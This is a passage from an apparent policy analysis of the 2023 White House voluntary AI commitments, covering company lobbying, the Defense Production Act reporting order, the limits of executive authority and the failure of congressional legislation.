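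It is also doubtful that the public gained much from those 101 days, because the scope clause left out models already on the market. In 2024, Buchanan cited Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude as evidence that companies were publishing their test results. Google released Gemini in December 2023 and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, both after the order, so promises made in November would have been early enough for those two models.

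A defender of the July agreement could fairly answer that nobody knew in the spring when the next powerful model would appear. If a company had released one in September, the promises would have been the only safeguard of their kind in place. The companies also promised in July to publish reports that anyone could read, whereas the order made them give test results only to the government. If Buchanan was right about the limits on compelling public disclosure, a faster order would not have replaced that promise.

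Speed is a convincing reason for the promises to have come first, but it explains much less about why so few binding measures followed. Officials presented the promises as a start. In August, Prabhakar said in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023) that market pressures limited how far companies could go by themselves, and that both the executive branch and Congress had to do more. Asked whether the coming order would include enforceable measures, she said only that many measures were under consideration and that action would be "fast". In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the companies as taking steps "now" while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action".

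Yet the Commerce Department took more than 300 days after the order to propose a rule for regular reporting by AI developers, and a proposed rule is not binding. Agencies did finish all the tasks that the order had set for the first 270 days on schedule, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), so they could work quickly when they had a deadline and the power to do the task. If rules commonly take a year or more and the technology changes within months, officials have good reason to get promises in the meantime, but they have equally good reason to start writing the rules right away.

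## What the companies wanted

Several of the companies publicly asked for binding rules before they signed the voluntary commitments. On 16 May 2023, twelve days after meeting Harris at the White House, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a Senate subcommittee to create a federal agency to license the most powerful AI models. If the administration chose voluntary commitments because the companies preferred them to law, either the companies didn't mean what they said or they were asking for less than they seemed to be.

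### What they said in public

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) addressed his case to Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican. The two senators later proposed a licensing framework of their own. Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-authors published a blog post about "superintelligence", or AI far more capable than people. Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI Disagree on Government Oversight of AI* quotes their view that projects above some threshold of capability or computing power would need "an international authority that can inspect systems, require audits" and restrict releases.

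Microsoft gave the most detail about what it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, called for licensing of powerful models at an event in Washington in May, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* In a list of 14 pledges dated 19 July, two days before the White House announcement, Microsoft (2023) explained how licensing might work. A company about to train a very large model would notify a new regulator, look for dangerous capabilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test the model several times before release. The data centers that run such models would need licenses too. On 12 September, the day eight more companies signed the commitments, Smith (2023) told senators that Microsoft supported Blumenthal and Hawley's plan for licenses under an independent oversight body.

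Google also accepted regulation but disagreed with OpenAI and Microsoft about who should do it. In April the NTIA asked for public comments on how to hold AI developers accountable, and it received more than 1,400 by the June deadline. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft asked for a new licensing agency in their comments. Google opposed a "Department of AI" and wanted existing regulators to oversee AI, with advice from a central body such as NIST. Scale AI, which signed the commitments in September, wrote that some rules already covered AI.

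Meta sounded more content with voluntary commitments. In a statement that FedScoop printed, Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, called them an important first step toward guardrails and a model for other governments. He didn't mention licensing or a new American law. Meta had a good reason to dislike licensing, because the company let anyone download the weights of many of its models, including Llama 2, which it had released on 18 July. Microsoft's scheme would require developers to control how they released a model according to its risks, which is hard to do once thousands of people have a copy.

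Other signatories described the commitments as a beginning. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, called them a "small but positive first step", VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* presented them as a contribution to the debate over new laws.

The licensing proposals, like the July text, concentrate on future models. Microsoft wrote that the aim was not to regulate the many existing AI models, and OpenAI wanted its international authority to deal only with projects above a threshold. The scope clause in the commitments likewise exempts every model on the market in July 2023. Nobody has said publicly who proposed that clause, and officials mainly worried about the next generation of models might have written it on their own. But the clause is the closest match between what the companies asked for and what they signed. The focus on future models also made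 supporting a licensing law a smaller concession than it sounded, since such a law might not have affected anything the companies were then selling.

### What they lobbied for

The best records of private lobbying come from Europe, where officials had to release them under freedom of information rules. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used these records to describe OpenAI's work on the EU's draft AI Act. The draft imposed strict duties, including transparency and human oversight, on systems classed as "high risk". In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not high risk in itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. In the paper, OpenAI described its safeguards at length and asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed a model as high risk if its text or images could pass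 for human work. The European Parliament left that amendment out of the version it approved in June 2023.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI was basically saying "trust us to self-regulate". That would also fairly describe the July commitments. But OpenAI wrote the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, and a spokesperson said that both the law and the company's public discussion of the technology had since changed. OpenAI also supported a separate category in the Act for large general-purpose models, with fewer duties. Someone could consistently want licenses for much more powerful systems and think that GPT-3 needed no such rules.

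Still, OpenAI asked for less regulation when officials proposed a specific binding rule for a product it already sold. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied the EU, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for risky purposes, not on those that build general-purpose models. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's support for licensing the companies that build models. In May 2023, the same month he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act. He later took this back.

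The most direct evidence from Washington is *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024), which reports that many companies sounded cooperative about regulation in public but tended to favor permissive or voluntary rules in closed-door meetings. If the seven signatories did the same in spring 2023, their calls for licensing are weak evidence of what they wanted. But the report covers companies' lobbying in general and doesn't show that any of the seven asked Zients or Reed for voluntary commitments instead of an order.

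The amount of lobbying is easier to establish than its content. The advocacy group Public Citizen went through the disclosure forms that lobbyists file with the House. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, counts 3,410 lobbyists working on AI and related issues in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before. (The 2023 figure counts people once for each client; there were 2,136 individuals.) Microsoft had 60 and Amazon 35. Of the total, 1,117 reported lobbying the White House, and the quarterly number rose from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the fourth.

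These numbers are weak evidence about the July commitments. Only about a fifth of the lobbyists worked for tech companies and their trade groups, and the count includes people lobbying on self-driving cars and facial recognition. Public Citizen attributes much of the increase in White House lobbying to the October order, which came after the commitments. About three times as many lobbyists reported contacting each chamber of Congress as reported contacting the White House, so if lobbying prevented binding rules, it probably did so more through Congress.

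Later events make the companies' enthusiasm for licensing look shallow. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly submitted edits to a draft voluntary framework, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026). Altman may have changed his mind, or adapted to an administration that disliked regulation. Either way, we learn little about what he would have accepted in 2023, when nobody put a licensing bill to a vote.

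### How much the promises added to existing practice

If the companies got the terms they wanted, the commitments should have required little that they weren't already doing. Microsoft's list of pledges helps test this because it mentions current practice alongside the new promises. OpenAI's practice is also fairly clear, since it had published a long report on GPT-4's risks in March 2023.

| Commitment | Existing practice by June 2023 | What the July text added |
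|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Microsoft used teams from several disciplines. OpenAI had also brought in outside experts to test GPT-4. | Outside experts for every major release in scope, and a list of dangers to examine |
| Sharing information | Microsoft shared news of cyber threats through existing channels. | A forum for AI safety, with rivals as members |
| Protecting weights | Microsoft controlled access to its AI systems and investigated insider threats. | Specific protection for the unreleased weights of models in scope |
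| Bounties | Microsoft had a bug bounty program. OpenAI opened one in April, mainly for ordinary security flaws. | Rewards for reports of unsafe behavior, or simply adding AI to an existing program |
| Markers of origin | Microsoft had announced labels for AI-generated images in May. | Markers for audio too, and a tool for checking whether content came from the company's system |
| Public reports | OpenAI published "system cards" on its models, and Microsoft published "transparency notes" on its AI services. | A report on every significant new model in scope, including safety tests |
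| Research on social risks | Microsoft funded outside research and had staff working on responsible AI. | Nothing definite |
| Large social problems | The companies already advertised such work. | Nothing definite |

For Microsoft and OpenAI, most of the commitments meant doing familiar things more regularly. Microsoft, for example, had said in May that it would attach signed information about origin to images from two of its products, using a standard from an industry group it had helped to found. It expected to finish by the end of 2023. For images, the July commitments added little to this plan. OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that it was developing tools to detect AI-generated images, so the promise of a checking tool was not entirely new either.

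External testing also required little of Microsoft at first. It was offering customers OpenAI's models, and for those it promised only to pass on whatever test results OpenAI made available. It promised independent testers only for highly capable models it might train itself in the future. A company that had never used outside testers would have had to change more.

A White House official told reporters that the commitments would change the status quo for the companies in some cases, according to FedScoop. The most plausible case is information sharing. Before the Frontier Model Forum, competing developers had no forum of their own for comparing dangerous capabilities. The government seems to have asked for one, since Neuberger had raised the idea in April. By 19 July the forum's four founders had agreed to work with the White House on a forum that would recommend safety standards, according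 to a joint pledge reproduced by Microsoft. Outsiders would be able to check whether a company met the standards, and the four promised the White House a progress report at the end of the year.

The companies may have wanted this forum as much as officials did. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and some researchers had worried that it would keep companies from cooperating on safety. Ee and O'Brien suggested that the White House's endorsement might ease that concern.

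The lack of any promise on training data, which Neuberger had also raised, is stronger evidence of company influence. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their data secret, and some authors and artists were already accusing them of using copyrighted work without permission. Nobody involved has publicly explained why the subject was left out, and officials may have dropped it for their own reasons. But it is the best-documented gap between what the White House raised and what the companies promised. The omission of watermarks for text is weaker evidence because, as Ee and O'Brien note, marking text is technically difficult.

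Studies of the companies' later conduct can't show how much the promises changed it. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The July signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 44.6 percent. The researchers suspect the July group scored higher because the commitments fit its business better.

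### The charge that the incumbents set the terms

Critics thought the White House had given the companies too large a role. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR she was disappointed to see people with a financial stake in AI at the forefront of the announcements. She wanted companies in the conversation but not leading it. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suggested that the commitments were vague because the companies would not have agreed to anything more specific.

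The record mostly supports Ajunwa. The White House held listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, but these gave them much less say than negotiating the text would have. The commitments were already in preparation when Biden met outside critics in June.

Victor Menaldo's complaint that established companies use such agreements to gain an advantage over newcomers is less convincing here. The July commitments imposed nothing on companies that didn't sign, and their main duties applied only to models stronger than any then available, which few newcomers could build. Smaller rivals had more reason to worry about a law. O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some experts and competitors feared regulation would favor the leading companies because small firms might not be able to afford to comply. Leaders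 who mainly wanted to keep others out should have preferred licensing to voluntary commitments. That motive could explain why OpenAI and Microsoft called for licenses, but it doesn't explain why the administration chose voluntary commitments.

A defender of the White House would reply that it had to work with these companies because only they had the systems and knew them well. Outsiders could not test an unreleased model without its developer's permission, and the government had no testing body of its own. Lawmakers still relied on lobbyists' expertise in 2024 because think tanks, nonprofit groups and universities struggled to keep up with the technology, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*.

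This is a strong reason to consult the companies but a weak reason to let them decide their own obligations. Drug makers know more about their new drugs than regulators do, but the government still requires clinical trials. Prabhakar also compared AI to medicine in the August 2023 interview that Fortune published. She said that medicine had once been a trade in untested powders and syrups, and that trials had made drugs safe enough to use even though nobody can predict exactly how a pill will affect a particular person. She thought AI had to go through a similar change.

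In that interview a reporter asked Prabhakar, who had just helped secure the commitments, which had been hardest to get. She named none, but acknowledged that, whatever the companies' intentions, "the realities of operating in the market are, by definition, a constraint" on how far they could go.

Her point also offers a more charitable way to reconcile the companies' public statements with the modest text they signed. A company that wants to spend three extra months testing a model won't promise to do so alone, because a rival may take its customers in the meantime. If a law made every developer wait, the company would lose much less and might sincerely support the law. A joint promise helps a little because the main rivals make it together, but each company still has to trust the others to keep it. The columnist Kevin Roose, in an assessment excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Do the White House’s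 A.I. Commitments Stack Up?*, described the signatories as including "bitter rivals" and thought getting them to agree to anything was progress.

The market argument explains why no company promised to hold back a model that failed its tests, since that could mean losing a year's sales. But the companies could have extended the commitments on bounties and public reports to existing models at little cost, so the argument doesn't explain why those models were left out.

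### Whether preference explains the form or the terms

The companies' preferences poorly explain why the agreement was voluntary. People familiar with the plans said in a report carried by Gulf News that the companies made their pledges at the White House's request. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* says that the administration "crafted" them. Microsoft had a reason to flatter the president, and the same post praises him for bringing the industry together to "hammer out" the steps, which suggests the companies helped with the wording. But Neuberger's questions in April and Buchanan's memory of the May meeting also suggest that it was officials who proposed promises.

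The White House could not have given OpenAI and Microsoft the licensing law they were asking for. Only Congress could create a licensing agency, and it had no prospect of doing so by July. Even if all seven companies had sincerely wanted licenses, the administration would have had to offer something else that summer. When officials found a way to require reports of safety tests in October, they required them. Buchanan later denied that the companies had asked for this. An administration that let the companies choose between voluntary commitments and binding rules would have had no reason to impose the requirement.

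The companies' private wishes may have discouraged officials from trying something binding sooner, such as a short order in July. Henshall's reporting makes this plausible, but there is no public evidence that the companies asked the White House to delay binding action. They were clearly willing to sign the commitments. Otherwise, officials would have had no agreement to announce and would have had to wait for the later executive order.

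The companies' preferences explain the terms of the commitments much better, since any company could refuse to sign. Microsoft's separate list gives some idea of what was left out so that all seven would sign. Microsoft was willing to write a safety plan before training any highly capable model, publish an annual report on how it managed AI risks, and support a public registry of high-risk systems, none of which is in the common text. A promise to "support" a registry commits a company to very little, but a safety plan before training would have been a real addition.

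The administration could have sought a stricter agreement with only the four companies that came to the White House in May. Adding Amazon, Inflection and Meta covered more of the industry, but it also gave three more companies the power to reject a term. For Meta, that power mattered most on the release of model weights, because a strict promise there would have threatened its whole approach to AI.

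## What the president could order without Congress

Biden's October 2023 order told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training, security and safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War. Congress had given him no new power over AI since the companies made their commitments in July. The claim that the administration chose voluntary commitments because it lacked the authority to impose requirements therefore depends on how much the act allowed.

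### How the October order worked

The Defense Production Act is mainly for getting goods for national defense. The president can make factories fill government orders first, or subsidize things the country can't make enough of. Section 705 also lets the president demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Biden's order doesn't specify which section it used, but it was probably section 705, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 legal survey.

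The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a dual-use foundation model. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards for users.

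Nobody can be sure that a model fits this description before it has been built and tested. The order therefore set a provisional threshold based on the amount of computing used in training, which a company can estimate in advance. Developers had to report on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mostly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster running at that speed would take about 11.6 days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. Building one would take about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on the chip speed given in *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

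Each developer had to report on:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and what the company did to secure them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done in response

Until NIST published guidance on red-teaming, the last item covered any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run none had no results to report. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the order held companies accountable "to make sure they're actually doing the safety tests". That overstated the order, which required reports on tests but did not clearly require the tests themselves, although few companies would want to tell the Commerce Department that they hadn't run any.

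The order gave nobody the power to license a developer, set a passing score or stop a release. Buchanan acknowledged in the same interview that it "doesn't limit what they can develop". The public could not see the reports either, because Section 705 bars the government from publishing what it collects unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense.

Like the scope clause in the July commitments, the reporting threshold excluded the models then on the market. Nearly a year later, the Commerce Department still thought that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below it. But developers also had to report planned training, so the government could learn about a model before it was trained. By contrast, the July promise to bring in outside testers applied only to major public releases.

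For cloud computing, Biden used a second old law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared an emergency regulate transactions involving foreigners. The order told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model. Biden relied on an emergency that Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks, and told Congress in *House Document 118-75* that the threat was still "unusual and extraordinary". LawAI found that this part of the order caused much less controversy. However, it could do little about an American company training a model for itself.

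### From a survey to a proposed rule

Commerce met its deadline on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The bureau did not need to write a regulation first.

Because a survey collects information only once and Biden had asked for reports "on an ongoing basis", the bureau proposed a regulation, which the Federal Register (2024) printed on 11 September. Every quarter, a company would tell the bureau by email whether it planned to cross either threshold in the next six months. If it had such plans, the bureau would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this every quarter for seven more quarters.

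The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It estimated that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time.

Officials worked to connect all this with defense. They wrote that manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software, and that more general models could improve these products. The government therefore needed to know whether American companies were developing enough of these models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could sabotage or misuse them. It seems that officials wanted the test results first and then looked for a military reason to ask for them. Still, the reason isn't far-fetched, since an unreliable model in a missile launcher would be a defense problem.

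The public comment period ended on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The bureau appears never to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The January 2024 survey thus seems to have been the only binding demand Commerce made of AI developers under section 705.

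The survey also weakens the argument that the administration chose voluntary commitments in July 2023 because it lacked authority, since the bureau could probably have sent one without a new order. Obama had delegated the power to Commerce in 2012, and the bureau regularly surveys industries that matter to defense. According to LawAI, it had last done so for AI in 1994. If officials had given themselves the same 88 days from the chief executives' meeting on 4 May 2023, the survey would have gone out on 31 July, ten days after the companies announced their commitments. This estimate is optimistic because officials spent part of the summer and autumn deciding whom to survey and what to ask.

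### A law for each commitment

The administration had other powers in July 2023 besides the Defense Production Act.

Under the export control rules, Commerce can require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or data abroad. Showing a controlled item to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. A control on model weights would therefore have required developers to monitor who had access, including their own staff. It would not have covered weights already published, because the rules generally exempt published material. A ban on publishing weights would also have raised a free speech problem, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software.

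The bureau can move quickly with these controls. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter that required licenses for certain chip sales to China and Russia with immediate effect. In its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule that extended the controls to the weights of some advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described the restrictions on weights as the first of their kind. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). However, the Trump administration made much more aggressive use of export controls in 2026.

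Consumer protection law is broader but slower. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. LawAI suggests the FTC could model its approach on its long data security campaign, in which it sued companies for protecting customers' data badly. Most of those cases ended in settlements that required better practices and outside audits. The FTC can also demand confidential information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. It might also be able to sue a company that misled consumers by breaking a public promise about safety, which would give voluntary commitments some legal force. But its job is to protect consumers, and commentators have called its powers an "awkward tool" against dangers like weapons development.

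Similarly, civil rights laws cover discrimination carried out with the help of AI, but they don't let the government order an AI company to study bias.

The president can also set conditions for companies that sell to the government, as long as the conditions are reasonably related to economical and efficient purchasing. Courts apply this test leniently, and LawAI thinks they would probably uphold safety conditions in AI contracts. Federal contracts for refrigerators, for example, already include clauses about chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a reason to accept such conditions because they did a lot of business with the government. To reach companies without federal contracts, the government could have forbidden its suppliers to deal with anyone who ignored the conditions. LawAI calls that idea novel and aggressive but likely to survive in court.

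The table applies these powers to the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Most useful power in July 2023 | What the government could have required |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Defense Production Act; contract conditions | Results of tests that companies had already run, and new tests by its own suppliers |
| Sharing information | Defense Production Act | Reports to the government, but not to rival companies |
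| Protecting weights | Defense Production Act; export controls | Reports on security, and a license before foreigners could get unpublished weights |
| Bounties | Contract conditions | Bounty programs at its own suppliers |
| Markers of origin | Contract conditions | Markers in the products it bought |
| Public reports | Defense Production Act; contract conditions | Much the same information in confidence, and public reports from its own suppliers |
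| Research on social risks | Civil rights and consumer protection law | No research, only penalties for discrimination or deception |
| Large social problems | Grants and subsidies | Nothing, though it could pay for the work |

The government could thus have demanded information relevant to four commitments: red-teaming, sharing information, protecting weights and public reports. It had much less power over what the companies did. Section 705 let officials ask a company how it guarded its weights, for example, but not order it to improve its security.

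Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve a voluntary agreement among companies that serves the national defense, and companies that act on it get a defense against antitrust suits. Such an agreement could have eased the antitrust worries about the promised information-sharing forum. The July text from the White House doesn't mention section 708.

Buchanan's remarks to the Washington AI Network in June 2024 mostly fit this picture. He was right that the government couldn't require watermarks or public disclosure of training data sources, except perhaps from its own suppliers. He added that the executive branch had few powers over copyright because the Copyright Office belongs to Congress. This lack of authority may help explain why the July 2023 commitments left out training data, since officials have little leverage when companies refuse something the government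 can't require.

Buchanan also said the government had no power to require more secure AI systems. It couldn't impose a general duty, but he made it sound as if officials could do nothing. Seven months later, the administration placed export controls on model weights. The same rule let most countries buy more advanced chips if the suppliers met strict security standards. Both measures concerned foreign access, so neither replaced the July promise to guard against thieves and disloyal employees at home. However, a company that needs a license to share its weights has a good reason to guard them.

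### The charge that Biden had already gone too far

Others thought the administration had claimed too much power. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) records a subcommittee hearing held on 21 March 2024 about the October order. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired it, considered Biden's use of the Defense Production Act illegal.

Thierer (2024), of the free-market R Street Institute, told the subcommittee that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head". He argued that Congress had written the law to encourage production and that Biden was using it to curtail innovation. He quoted a letter in which 20 state attorneys general made the same complaint. Chilson (2024), a former chief technologist of the FTC, accepted in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that existing law supported much of the order,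 but he called the reporting section a misuse of the act. The Washington Times (2024) reported his warning that the government would be able to monitor a whole industry for risks unrelated to production.

Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, replied that Biden was right to act alone because "this is not a serious Congress". That may be a good reason for a president to use all his existing powers, but it doesn't give him new ones. When Republican Tim Burchett asked whether Congress would be better suited to regulate AI, Thierer agreed, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*.

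The most careful version of the complaint came the following January from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) argued from the act's wording and history that Congress had consistently meant it to secure physical supplies in a crisis. Gerald Ford used the act to speed up the Alaska oil pipeline, and Trump used it to get ventilators during the pandemic. Mehra thought Biden had already stretched it in 2022, when he invoked it over a shortage of baby formula, and that possible future dangers from AI were even further from its purpose. The wording of section 705 gives her some support, because it covers information the president needs to administer the act or to study industry's ability to support defense, and doesn't mention public safety in general.

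LawAI found the main public objections "legally dubious", though it agreed that the order was unusual. Congress has repeatedly widened the Defense Production Act's definition of national defense, which now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and section 705 gives the president broad discretion. But earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas Biden wanted companies to keep reporting indefinitely. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected that even ordinary surveys in peacetime would intrude on American businesses. When LawAI published its analysis, nobody had challenged the reporting requirement in court.

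The defenders seem to have the stronger argument about reports. Thierer's point about production would be strong against an order that blocked a model, but Biden's order did not do that. Asking a company for the results of its own tests is much closer to an industrial survey than to a licensing system. Critics have a stronger case about what might have come next, because a government that collects reports on dangerous models may well want to stop one of them, and the act provides no obvious way to do so.

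Some lawyers and policy experts have looked for ways the president could regulate AI without Congress. *The White House Chapter*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, suggests that presidents could do more with grants, contracts, emergency powers and the Defense Production Act. LawAI describes a theoretical scheme in which the government would allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety conditions. It thinks this unlikely because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. LawAI says existing law is not enough for a full licensing system.

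Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, came to a similar conclusion about a review system that the Trump administration was considering. They doubted that the Defense Production Act would let a president force companies to hand over models for vetting, and recommended voluntary testing. They were considering a harder demand than Biden's, because a company that submits a model for testing gives up much more than one that reports on its own tests. But even though both writers are wary of regulation, they recommended roughly the approach Biden had chosen in July 2023.

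### The risk of losing in court

Even when a statute seemed to authorize what officials wanted to do, they had to consider whether judges would agree. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine had made that authority harder to establish. Under the doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide something of great economic or political importance, and a broad phrase in an old law may not be enough.

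The Supreme Court set out the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. During Obama's presidency, the Environmental Protection Agency had written a plan to change how power plants generated electricity. The agency thought Congress had authorized the plan by telling it to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's Major Questions Doctrine and AI Regulation* explains that the Court disagreed and required "clear congressional authorization". On this reasoning, a president who announced a licensing system for AI under a 1950 law could expect to lose in court.

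Biden's administration had recently suffered such defeats. The Washington Examiner's *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government's private sector regulation* recalled that courts had blocked his plans to forgive $430 billion of student debt and to make private employers require COVID vaccines or tests. In both cases the administration had relied on general language in an older law. The Supreme Court rejected the debt plan on 30 June 2023, three weeks before the AI companies came to the White House. White House lawyers almost certainly knew about the decision, but no public evidence shows that it affected the talks.

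The major questions doctrine threatens some uses of the Defense Production Act more than others. A reporting duty that takes 15 rich companies a few hundred hours each is hard to describe as a major question, although an opponent might argue that controlling AI is important enough to count. A rule that could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market would be easy to challenge. Even military uses of the act may be at risk. An article from the National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2025) describes a hypothetical in which large defense contractors challenge a wartime mobilization under the act and have a strong case. It attributes this partly to the end of *Chevron* deference, a rule that made judges accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court abandoned that rule only in June 2024, so the change can't explain a decision made in 2023.

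Voluntary commitments avoided this risk, since a company can hardly sue to overturn its own promise. They may also have made the October order less likely to be challenged in court. A company that had stood beside the president in July and promised to publish its safety tests would have looked foolish suing in January to avoid sending them to the Commerce Department. Fortune reported that the order built on the commitments, though officials have not said that protection from lawsuits was part of the plan.

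### How much the missing powers explain

A lack of legal authority does not explain well why reports to the government were left voluntary in July. Officials could have required them under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as they did in October, when the legal risk was no lower. They may not have been ready in July. In June they were still listing the regulations that might apply to AI, and Biden, who had just lost a case over his use of an old statute, had reason to check the next one carefully. The act also weakens Zients's claim that the government needed a new law to get experts, since section 703 already let agency heads hire people outside the normal civil service system and pay them more.

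The explanation is much better for watermarks, bounties and public reports. No statute allowed the government to demand these of every developer, and the companies' agreement was the only way to get them quickly across the industry. Conditions in government contracts could have partly substituted for that agreement, and the administration could have tried them sooner.

Watermarks provide the best evidence that the lack of power made a difference. According to Fortune, Biden had made labeling a priority because of the danger of false pictures and voices. By October he had a large staff working on the order and was willing to use a wartime law against some of the country's richest companies, but he told the Commerce Department only to write guidance on labeling AI-generated content.

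## Why no law came from Congress in 2023 and 2024

Congress could have given the administration the powers it lacked over watermarks, bounties and public reports, but it passed no law on frontier models in 2023 or 2024. The White House was already asking companies for voluntary commitments in spring 2023, when senators had barely begun to discuss a bill. The common explanation that Biden relied on commitments because of gridlock therefore works only if officials expected the gridlock.

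### The privacy bill that failed in 2022

On 20 July 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2. No congressional committee had before readied a comprehensive privacy bill for a floor vote, according to Brookings' *Federal privacy negotiators should accept victory gracefully* (2022). The bill would have limited companies to the personal data they reasonably needed and let people sue over some violations. It also covered the kind of AI that most worried the administration at the time. It would have required companies to check the algorithms behind important decisions for discrimination, and the largest holders of data to record a more detailed assessment.

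The House never voted on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. Democrats controlled both chambers in 2022, and the two people who did most to stop the bill were Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker, decided whether the House would vote, as Duball explained in *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act*. Officials in California, her home state, had lobbied her because the bill would override much of the state's privacy law. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* argues that few privacy experts outside California thought the state's law was stronger. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the commerce committee, said the bill had "major enforcement holes". She also said Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had indicated there was "no way" it would come up there, according to IAPP's *Cantwell's opposition stymies federal privacy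 law prospects* (2022).

A popular technology bill failed under one-party control, even though leading Republicans in both chambers had helped negotiate it. Disputes over state law and enforcement stopped it, rather than partisan gridlock. After Republicans took over the House in January 2023, any new bill faced the same obstacles and also needed support from both parties. A White House official who had watched this happen could reasonably have doubted that an AI law would pass.

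Still, the privacy negotiators had produced a detailed bill and taken it through a committee. Congress had no comparable bill on frontier models in 2023.

### What Congress had on paper in July 2023

Schumer chose three senators to work on AI with him: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They first met as a group on 17 May 2023, the day after Altman's testimony, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Schumer meets with bipartisan group of senators to build a coalition* (2023) reported that they agreed any plan had to be bipartisan. Their meeting came 13 days after the chief executives' visit to the White House. If Buchanan was right that Biden and Harris called the White House meeting to discuss voluntary commitments, they had chosen that approach before the senators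 leading the work on a law first met as a group.

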